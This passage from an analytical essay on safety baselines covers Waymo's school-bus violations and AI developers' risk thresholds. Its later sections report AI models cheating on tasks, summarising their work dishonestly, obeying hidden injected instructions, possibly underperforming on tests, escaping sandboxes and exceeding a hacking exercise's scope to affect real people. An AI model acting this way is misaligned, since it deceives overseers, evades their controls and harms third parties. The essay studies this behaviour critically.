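
Koopman and Widen describe another way the first premise can fail. Suppose automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the national average, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer might then drive worse than a person would in the same car. If so, people driving cars with automatic emergency braking would save more lives than automated cars would, even if the automated cars save some lives by replacing their users' older ones.

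### School buses in Austin

Passing a stopped school bus with its stop arm out is illegal in every US state. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after one of its cars in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged that similar incidents had likely happened before, given how far Waymo's cars drive.

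School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that record vehicles that illegally pass them. In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD counted 19 violations by the company's cars as of 20 November, or about 1.5 a week since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of those five, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. By January the count was 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025.

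Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its filing to the regulator, NHTSA. The cars are designed to move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how they predict other road users' behaviour, and some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on because the software wrongly classed them as blocking it. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this fault and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

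The violations continued, and at least one had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal body that investigates transport accidents, describes that violation, which happened on 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its system sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

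### Compliance or comparison

Waymo answered its critics partly by comparing its cars with human drivers. It said the November update had made the cars better than people around school buses, and it refused to suspend service at school times, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). When it announced the recall, it also cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). But its Safety Board still decided on a recall after considering how often people illegally pass school buses. The recall report does not give that rate.

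The authorities asked Waymo to comply with the law. The school district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could "guarantee" that its cars would obey the law. Writing for NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether the company had stopped driving at those times or planned to. The agency's formal questions, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), covered whether Waymo believed its approach complied with each traffic law on school buses and how many times each car had met a stopped school bus. None of the 12 questions was about how often human drivers break the same laws.

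In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

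No published figure shows whether Waymo or human drivers did better around Austin's buses. An opinion article in School Transportation News compared violations per vehicle, and the district's police compared repeat offences:

| Comparison | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in Austin by January | 24 | About 7,000 |
| Violations per vehicle | 1 for every 4 cars | 1 for every 263 vehicles |
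| Repeat violations | 23 after the first, if the fleet counts as one driver | About 2% of those cited received a second citation |
| Violations per stopped bus encountered | Not published | Not published |

Waymo looks harmless in the first row because its fleet was tiny. In the second row it looks about 65 times worse than people, but a robotaxi runs all day. If it covers ten times the distance of a private car, the ratio falls to about 6.5, and it falls further if many of the region's cars never go near an Austin school bus. The third row counts a fleet of 100 cars as a single person.

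The last row would be the fair test. Education Week (2026) reported that Waymo's safety chief said its cars met school buses thousands of times a week and were "superior to human drivers". If the cars met 3,000 stopped buses a week nationwide, the 1.5 weekly violations in Austin alone would mean at least one violation per 2,000 encounters. Nobody outside the company can check the claim without the same rate for human drivers. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, also suspects that many violations went unrecorded in places where buses have no cameras.

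### How dangerous the violations were

The expected harm from these violations was very small. American drivers illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, according to Education Week. From 2014 to 2023, other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses, according to NHTSA. That is roughly one death per 12 million illegal passes, so 24 violations would cause about 0.000002 deaths on average. This estimate is rough and leaves out injuries, but even if it were a hundred times too low, the expected number of deaths would be only 0.0002.

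The pause the district demanded could have caused more harm than it prevented. By Waymo's figures for Austin, each million miles driven by people instead of its cars would add about 2.7 injury crashes. If the pause shifted 100,000 miles a week to human drivers, it would cause about one extra injury crash a month. If the three premises hold, Waymo was right to refuse.

Still, the authorities had other reasons to demand compliance. One is that courts judge a driver's conduct in the particular case. Koopman and Widen point out that saving a thousand lives does not excuse a person who then kills somebody through negligence, and they want computer drivers held to the same standard. A defender of Waymo can reply that the district treats people more gently, since it mails human drivers a citation and lets them keep driving. But Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, told The Texas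 Tribune (2026) that ticketed people tend not to reoffend, while "the Waymos were not learning".

Another reason is that the harm was avoidable. In the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020), Burton, a safety engineer at Bosch, argues that developers have a duty to remove risks that a more rigorous process would have avoided, whatever the accident statistics. This is close to ALARP. Once Waymo's engineers had found the cause, the cost of correcting the software was unlikely to be grossly disproportionate even to a small benefit. A comparison with human drivers can justify keeping the cars on the road while the company works on a fault, but not leaving it unfixed.

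### One error in every car

Waymo's August release put one fault into its whole fleet within weeks, whereas a person who misjudges a school bus does not pass the habit on to other drivers. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 because some had entered closed motorway lanes or had not stayed stopped for police hand signals. According to NHTSA, another recall that year concerned software that might slow a car for a flooded road and then drive it into the water.

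Shared faults weaken the comparison of averages, because a fleet's past record may be a poor guide to its next software release. The feature that gives way to buses had been in Waymo's cars before August without causing this behaviour. Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before anyone withdrew it. The insurers' comparison and Waymo's own would show such a cluster only after the crashes had happened.

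The best reply is that shared software also spreads corrections. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, and no government could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly. But the advantage depends on the correction working, and the later incidents in Austin put that in doubt. A company can limit the damage by releasing new software to a few cars first. This can reveal common faults, but those few cars may not encounter a rare situation before the rest of the fleet gets the same software.

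Machines also make some mistakes that few people would make. Burton gives the example of an automated car that is worse than a person at recognising motorway construction workers. The car could still have an excellent average safety record, because most miles of road have no construction workers on them. Defenders of using the average point out that people make mistakes machines don't, such as driving drunk, and that a death from a familiar cause is no better than one from an unfamiliar cause. But other road users protect themselves by predicting what a driver will do, and a construction worker cannot anticipate an error that no human driver makes.

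### Who bears the risk

The construction workers would also be worse off than before, although road users as a whole would be safer. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The second premise approves of this because 900 fewer people die. The European Commission's 2020 ethics report rejects it, on the ground that no category of road user should face a higher risk than before. In the notation of the baseline rule, that requires

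r(g) ≤ b(g) for every group g,

where r(g) is the automated cars' rate of harm to the group and b(g) is the human drivers' rate.

The obvious objection is that this rule would prevent the 900 lives from being saved. It would even ban a car that saved 1,000 occupants but killed one more pedestrian. But engineers can often give up part of the gain to protect the group that would be worse off, for example by slowing the cars near crossings. A ban would be hard to defend only if no such change were possible. The British draft principle is looser, since it forbids only a disproportionate increase in any group's risk.

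Small groups also make the rule hard to apply, because a fleet may have only a few crashes involving each group. Waymo had three with cyclists in the insurers' study. If a fleet were exactly as safe as human drivers for each of 20 groups, about half the groups would still show a higher crash rate than with human drivers by chance. A regulator therefore has to name the groups in advance and say how much evidence of extra risk it needs before it acts.

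Passengers also accept a robotaxi's risk in exchange for a ride, but a child leaving a school bus is exposed to it without consenting or getting a ride. British regulators make a similar distinction by setting a stricter risk limit for the public than for workers. However, the child did not consent to the risk from human drivers either, and benefits if the robotaxi replaces a more dangerous car. This answers the objection as long as the child's own risk falls. If it rises, a lower average risk does not compensate the child, because the gain goes to the passengers.

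### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child suffered minor injuries. The car had slowed from 17 miles per hour to 6, and Waymo defended it by saying that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same position would have hit the child at about 14. A car has less than a fifth as much energy at 6 miles per hour as at 14, which makes a large difference to how badly it could injure a child.

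According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency is instead investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Comparing the car with the modelled driver cannot settle this, because the model starts at the speed the car was already doing.

If the Waymo car had already been driving at 15 miles per hour, the limit in the school zone ahead, and had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped before it reached the child. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 takes 15² = 225. Waymo can fairly say that its speed was legal and that this calculation benefits from hindsight,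 but people expect careful drivers to slow down early near a school.

### How much safer people want the cars to be

Surveys suggest that many people would reject the rule that any improvement is enough. In 2018 Peng Liu and colleagues asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, with some judging human-driven cars and others self-driving ones. The researchers then compared the risk levels that equal shares of each group accepted. According to Koopman and Widen's summary, people might tolerate self-driving cars that are four to five times as safe as human drivers, but the cars would have to be a hundred times as safe to be broadly acceptable.

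Waymo's cars are about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers, measured by injury crashes. They would meet the lower standard but not the higher one, which would require a 99% reduction in those crashes.

In three studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan examined why people demand that self-driving cars be much safer than human drivers. They pointed to distrust of algorithms and to people's belief that they drive better than average. The second reason explains part of the demand, because if you think you crash half as often as the average driver, a car that halves the average crash rate seems no safer to you than driving yourself. Demanding a safer car is consistent with that belief, even if you are wrong about your driving.

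Survey answers are a poor guide to what people will do. Few people can intuitively grasp the difference between one death in 100 million miles and one in a billion, and respondents give up nothing by asking for a safer car. Real passengers also weigh the fare, the wait and the alternative of driving home tired. By October 2025 Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so many people had evidently not waited for a hundredfold improvement in safety. But these rides show only what passengers accept, because people who have doubts don't book and so aren't counted.

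People can also be less tolerant than their answers imply. Cruise suspended its service after one crash in San Francisco in October 2023, and the Austin school district demanded a halt over violations that had injured nobody. Neither reaction depended on whether the cars were two, five or a hundred times as safe as the average human driver.

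## Thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

Comparisons with human drivers work because crashes are common enough to count. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, worry mainly about disasters with no such record, for example an epidemic started with a model's help. They therefore test what a model can do, and treat certain levels of ability as signs that the risk may be too high without stronger safeguards. These levels are called capability thresholds, and developers publish them in policies called safety frameworks.

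At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Koessler and colleagues note that, under this promise, a company can define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. Companies have mostly chosen capabilities, which are easier to test than risk.

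### From a disaster to a test

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, goes from "unacceptable risk" to a decision in five steps. For biological weapons they are:

1. **Harm scenario.** The framework covers foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident.
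2. **Capability threshold.** OpenAI describes three tiers of ability. A model reaches Tier 2 if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Tier 3 if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can do all the engineering itself once connected to laboratory equipment.
3. **Tests.** The company sets the scores that would suggest a new tier before it runs the tests. A low score can help rule the tier out. A high score does not prove that the model has reached the tier, so OpenAI then looks at further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model.
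4. **Safeguards.** These depend on the model's abilities and on how the company releases it. Some of them, such as automatic monitoring for misuse, continue after release.
5. **Residual risk.** OpenAI considers the scale and probability of the harm that could still happen, adds a safety margin and does not deploy the model if the risk exceeds "acceptable levels".

OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold merely because it could not rule this out. This is a sensible way to handle an inconclusive test, but it settles only the question of capability. The decision to release the model depends on whether the risk is acceptable, and OpenAI gives no figure for an acceptable level.

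### A severity without a probability

The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion follow the definition of catastrophic risk in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and they determine which disasters count. OpenAI estimates both the severity and the probability of biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but does not say how likely a disaster may be before it must hold a model back. The April 2025 version of its separate Preparedness Framework sets a much higher severity threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and also sets no maximum probability.

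Two developers could both adopt OpenAI's wording unchanged even if one accepted 100,000 times as much risk as the other. For example, one might accept a 1 in 100 chance per year of an incident with 50 deaths, and the other a 1 in 10 million chance. Aviation's limit on catastrophic failures, by contrast, states both a severity and a frequency.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 2026) does not set a number of deaths as a threshold. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that small groups will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Readers could reasonably take "significantly" to mean a 10% increase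 or a tenfold one.

### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk limit

Koessler and colleagues propose filling this gap with risk thresholds, which are absolute limits on how likely and how severe a harm may be. A company would first set a risk threshold, then build a risk model that traces how an AI model's capabilities could lead to the harm. It would then work out the capability threshold, which is the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and base its decisions mainly on that.

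Here is how the calculation could go, with invented figures. A company accepts at most one extra biological attack per 1,000 years because of its model. Its analysts think that 20 small groups a year seriously try to build a weapon and that each has a 0.05% chance of success. The model's safeguards stop 95% of such groups from getting useful help. If Δp is the increase in a group's chance of success when the safeguards fail, then

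20 × 0.05 × Δp ≤ 0.001, so Δp ≤ 0.1 percentage points.

The capability threshold is therefore the point at which the model would triple a group's chance of success, from 0.05% to 0.15%. Testers can look for that level of help in trials with volunteers, but they would have to measure easier intermediate steps because success is so rare.

A risk threshold applies to the harm itself, which is its main advantage over a capability threshold chosen directly. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies tend to ask whether an ability could lead to a disaster and neglect how likely that is. This can make a capability threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse the ability have no access to the model.

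The same calculation shows why they would not let a risk threshold determine the decision. If the number of groups is really 200, the permitted increase falls to 0.01 points, and the model may raise a group's chance of success by at most a fifth. If it is 2, the model may raise that chance to as much as 21 times its present level. Nobody outside the intelligence services has good data on the number of groups, and an error of this size would move the capability threshold more than most disagreements about acceptable risk would. Model evaluations are also uncertain, but much less so.

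For now, Koessler and colleagues want a company to treat the risk estimate as one consideration among several. An estimate above the limit could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto, or to run further evaluations. The company could also keep a capability threshold even if the estimate suggests it is too loose, provided the model's benefits are large or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. This is reasonable because the estimates are poor, but a company that wants to release a model could use either of these reasons as an excuse.

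One suggestion for making an estimate harder to bias is to have a different assessor judge each stage of an attack, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. No assessor then knows which answer would produce a convenient total. Honest errors can still compound. If five assessors each give half the true probability, the product is 1/32 of the true value.

### Numbers for a catastrophe

A few scientists have proposed limits for the worst case. In December 2025 the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked AI companies for proof that they could reduce the annual risk of losing control of their systems to one in 100 million, a level he described as in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. Earlier that year, Max Tegmark and colleagues at MIT proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of a very advanced AI. They named it after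 the physicist Arthur Compton, who helped lead the American atomic bomb project. According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of the bomb destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million.

Neither number follows from a generally accepted method. If losing control killed all 8 billion people, Russell's limit would allow 80 expected deaths a year, which is few by the standards of most industries. But limits on large accidents usually tighten at least in proportion to the number of deaths. The loosest such limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people is about one in a million per year. Scaled in proportion to 8 billion deaths, it becomes one in 8 trillion per year, which is 80,000 times stricter than Russell's limit. Compton's figure applied to a single decision, so it can't be compared directly with a yearly limit.

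No developer could show from experience that a system's risk is below one in 100 million per year, because by the 3/N rule that would take 300 million years without a catastrophe. Russell therefore wants proof from the system's design. This makes his proposal more an argument that nobody yet knows how to build a system that would meet the threshold than a threshold for today's models.

### The EU Code and xAI

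The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to set acceptance criteria for each severe risk they identify, but lets them choose the level of risk they accept. For biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, a company must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, and may add risk estimates or other measures. At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier must add a higher one. The company must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and hold back or withdraw a model that doesn't meet its criteria.

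OpenAI's tiers and safety margins follow this pattern closely. The Code makes a company's reasoning easier to check, because a regulator can ask why a model is in Tier 1 and what margin the company applied. But two companies can still justify very different levels of risk because, unlike the EU's rules for driverless vehicles, the Code doesn't suggest a figure for acceptable risk.

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 is unusual in having numerical limits. Before deployment, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for dangerous help such as making weapons. It must also have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that puts a model under pressure to lie and checks whether its statement contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

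These are limits on violation rates, so anyone with the same questions can check them. They state how often violations may occur but not how severe they may be, which is the reverse of OpenAI's framework. A model that refuses 96% of restricted queries passes even if the other 4% include the most dangerous ones. A person can also try repeatedly. If each rewording of a request had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give them a better than even chance of an answer.

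The dishonesty limit is extremely loose, yet xAI's models have come close to it. The company reported rates of 43% for Grok 4 and 49% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so a result of 49% cannot show that the true rate is below the 50% limit. xAI didn't explain how it derived either limit. Like AILuminate's scores, the dishonesty rate doesn't apply to ordinary conversations, and the framework doesn't connect it to any amount of harm.

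### Baselines inside the thresholds

A capability threshold looks like an absolute limit, since a model either has the ability or lacks it. But "meaningful help" has to mean more help than a person could get from something else, and the frameworks differ in what that is:

| Threshold | What the model is compared with | Type of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological Tier 1 | Public information or search engines | Undated, so it moves as they improve |
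| OpenAI, biological Tier 2 | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 | Fixed date |
| OpenAI, loss of control Tier 2 | A human expert doing long, complex tasks | Human performance |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Fixed date |

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if a well-resourced team that wants to create a new weapon could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. The mention of 2023 is in a footnote to the word "otherwise".

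The date of the baseline affects how much risk a new model appears to add. In a trial that Anthropic ran before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, volunteers planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with the model scored 63%. If a later model raised the score to 66%, it would add 41 percentage points compared with the internet alone, but only 3 compared with Claude Opus 4. A fixed-date baseline therefore prevents a company from approving a large increase in danger as a series of small steps.

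OpenAI's 2021 baseline excludes ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and everything since. Anthropic's 2023 baseline includes GPT-4, so any help that GPT-4 already gave does not count towards the threshold. The two thresholds cover different people and weapons, so neither can be called stricter overall. But the choice of year affects the result in both, and neither company explains why it chose its year.

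A baseline fixed at a past date becomes harder to use as time passes. Volunteers in 2026 have learned from chatbots, and ordinary search engines now give AI-written answers, so testers have to reconstruct the conditions of 2021 by taking tools away. Once models have clearly crossed a threshold based on that baseline, every later model is in the same tier, and the company needs a higher tier or a different comparison to tell whether a new release adds danger.

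### Twice the pace of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has the most complicated baseline. The concern is that AI that speeds up AI research could bring every other danger sooner than anyone can prepare for it. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress.

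Write g for the pace at which AI capabilities improve, g₀ for the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and g₁ for the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. A dramatic acceleration requires

g ≥ 2 × g₀ and g ≥ 2 × g₁.

Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress would probably speed up further if the trend continued.

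Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic's example is a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, together equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale. At double the pace, the increase would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress alone, algorithms would become nine times as efficient in a year while computing power still tripled. The total increase would be 27-fold, which is only one and a half times the old pace. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to triple its pace for the overall pace to double.

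### Three revisions of the threshold

Anthropic's policy has had a threshold for AI research since October 2024, and the company rewrote it several times in 2026. In February, version 3.0 referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which uses a fixed-date baseline like OpenAI's. Readers pointed out that this could mean either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the pace of progress.

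The July revision addressed a harder case, in which AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to half its old pace because the easy discoveries were used up, but AI research restored the old pace. AI would have doubled the pace relative to progress without it, but there would be no visible acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because AI might continue only to offset the slowdown. It added that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

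The change makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway progress. It also makes the threshold harder to reach, since a company can depend heavily on automated research, with the oversight problems that brings, and remain below it. An outsider could fairly be suspicious when a company redefines a threshold it is approaching, but Anthropic declared this one met four months later.

### METR's estimate and Anthropic's announcement

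In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version it showed to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gave a central estimate just below two and admitted that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

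METR then made its own estimate. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, without payment, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

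Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding recent unreleased internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anyone who had only the public models could have argued that the pace had jumped once and not otherwise changed.

The policy requires comparing the pace of 1.9 with the pace of progress without AI's help. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without it would have been 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18, so 1.9 is about 1.6 times that rather than nearly double. On these figures, the pace would have to reach about 2.4 to be twice what Anthropic could expect without AI. The calculation assumes that the contributions add up and that AI gave no significant help before October 2025. If it did help earlier, the true multiple is higher. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded from the same evidence that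 Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns the company's future pace and the earlier statement concerns a single model.

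Counting expectations makes sense for an early warning because benchmarks measure finished models. By the time they show a doubling, the faster research has been under way for months. But outsiders can't check the result. The filing doesn't specify the future models, how much acceleration the company expects, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster.

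Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to several plans: ambitious security research, complete logs of critical AI development that other AI systems search for suspicious behaviour, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and public reports on all of this with outside review. It does not require the company to slow its research. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The policy requires a delay only in situations that depend on what competitors do. Otherwise, the company decides whether to pause.

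### Scoring the frameworks

Several groups have graded the frameworks. In 2024, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung published a rubric with seven criteria and 21 indicators that experts can use to award grades from A to F. The most detailed results come from Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit. In December 2025 they scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the process.

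The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with Anthropic at the top. Almost no company had set a numerical risk tolerance, named a capability at which it would pause development, or looked systematically for unknown risks. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52%, so the criteria don't demand the impossible up to about half marks. Beyond that, the complaint that they do has some merit, because they award marks for a numerical risk tolerance even where nobody can yet estimate the risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have since issued new frameworks, so the scores are partly out of date.

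In the December 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, only some of which concerned their safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

In 2025, Sam Coggins and colleagues examined what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework obliges the company to do. They classified each provision by whether it demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action. They concluded that the framework guaranteed no particular safety practice and allowed the chief executive to deploy systems with more dangerous capabilities than the rules otherwise permitted.

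All these studies grade what companies have written or disclosed, so a careful company with a vague document scores badly, and a careless one could raise its score by adding a number it never uses. xAI's limit on dishonesty would satisfy a demand for measurable criteria better than most of what Anthropic has written, but it seems unlikely to make anyone safer.

### Whether the confidence is justified

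A more serious objection is that companies declare risks low or acceptable on evidence that can't support the conclusion. METR (2026) made this criticism of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

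Capability tests may also understate what a model can do because the model may not show all its abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. A safety margin helps much less when a model deliberately performs badly than when errors are of a known size, because the company does not know how wide the margin should be.

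Developers can argue that a framework doesn't need to estimate risk precisely if it errs on the side of caution, as OpenAI does when it treats a threshold as crossed because it can't rule out that a model has crossed it. This works when the cautious assumption triggers a definite safeguard, but whether the safeguard reduces the risk to an acceptable level still depends on the judgement about residual risk.

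Outside review is the better reply. METR's access let it find the gap between Anthropic's public and private versions, and it still agreed that the risk from the July models was low. But a reviewer can make up for weak evidence only if readers have grounds to trust its conclusion, and here they must take METR's word without seeing most of what it saw. METR can publish its disagreement, but unlike an aviation regulator, which can refuse to certify an aircraft, it has no power to stop a release.

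## Comparing a new model with earlier ones

A developer that has set no limit on how often its models may misbehave can still check whether its newest model misbehaves less than the previous one. Developers publish such comparisons in their system cards. The following rates come from two digests of Anthropic's cards: *Section 4a*, which covers the April 2026 card, and a post by the agency Digital Applied (2026), which covers the June card.

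| New model | Violation | New model's rate | Earlier models' rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cheating on tasks done through a computer's graphical interface, despite a prompt against it | 3.8% | 31.6% (Opus 4.6), 20.6% (Sonnet 4.6) |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Summarising its own coding work dishonestly | 4.6% | 65.2% (Sonnet 4.6) |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Obeying instructions that an attacker hid in material it was reading | 0.41% | 2.09% (Opus 4.8) |

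These are large improvements, but they are measured against different baselines. Digital Applied compares the new model's honesty with that of Sonnet 4.6, which belongs to a less capable line of models, and its resistance to hidden instructions with that of Opus 4.8. A model that wrote dishonest summaries 30% of the time would also have looked like a success against a baseline of 65.2%.

Some new models do worse than earlier ones in some respects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the risk from misalignment as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Anthropic released both that model and Mythos 5.1, which it found less honest under pressure than its recent models. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the company's claim that Mythos 5.2 did as well as or better than recent models on most alignment measures, which implies that it did worse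 on some.

### One result, three verdicts

AI agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. Before releasing Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested its models in deliberately weakened sandboxes across more than 1,800 scenarios and counted how often they used material from outside the sandbox. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

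| Reference | Mythos 5.2 by comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (39%) | 92% lower | A large gain |
| Opus 5.5 (3.3%) | 0.2 percentage points lower | No clear change |
| Zero | About 56 violations in 1,800 scenarios | A failure |

With 1,800 scenarios per model, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5.2's difference from Opus 5.5 runs from 1.4 points lower to 1.0 point higher, so Mythos 5.2 could be somewhat better or worse.

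The headline of Pogorelec (2026), *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, is correct if the comparison is with Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 is a poor reference because, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took actions outside the scope of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and these affected real people and organisations. Improvement over an unusually bad model is weak evidence that a new model is safe enough, which is why French transport law requires a reference system with a good record.

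A reference level of zero is reasonable for an agent with access to confidential data, because a single escape may cause serious harm. It is less useful for choosing between models, since none of them meets it.

### What counts as an escape

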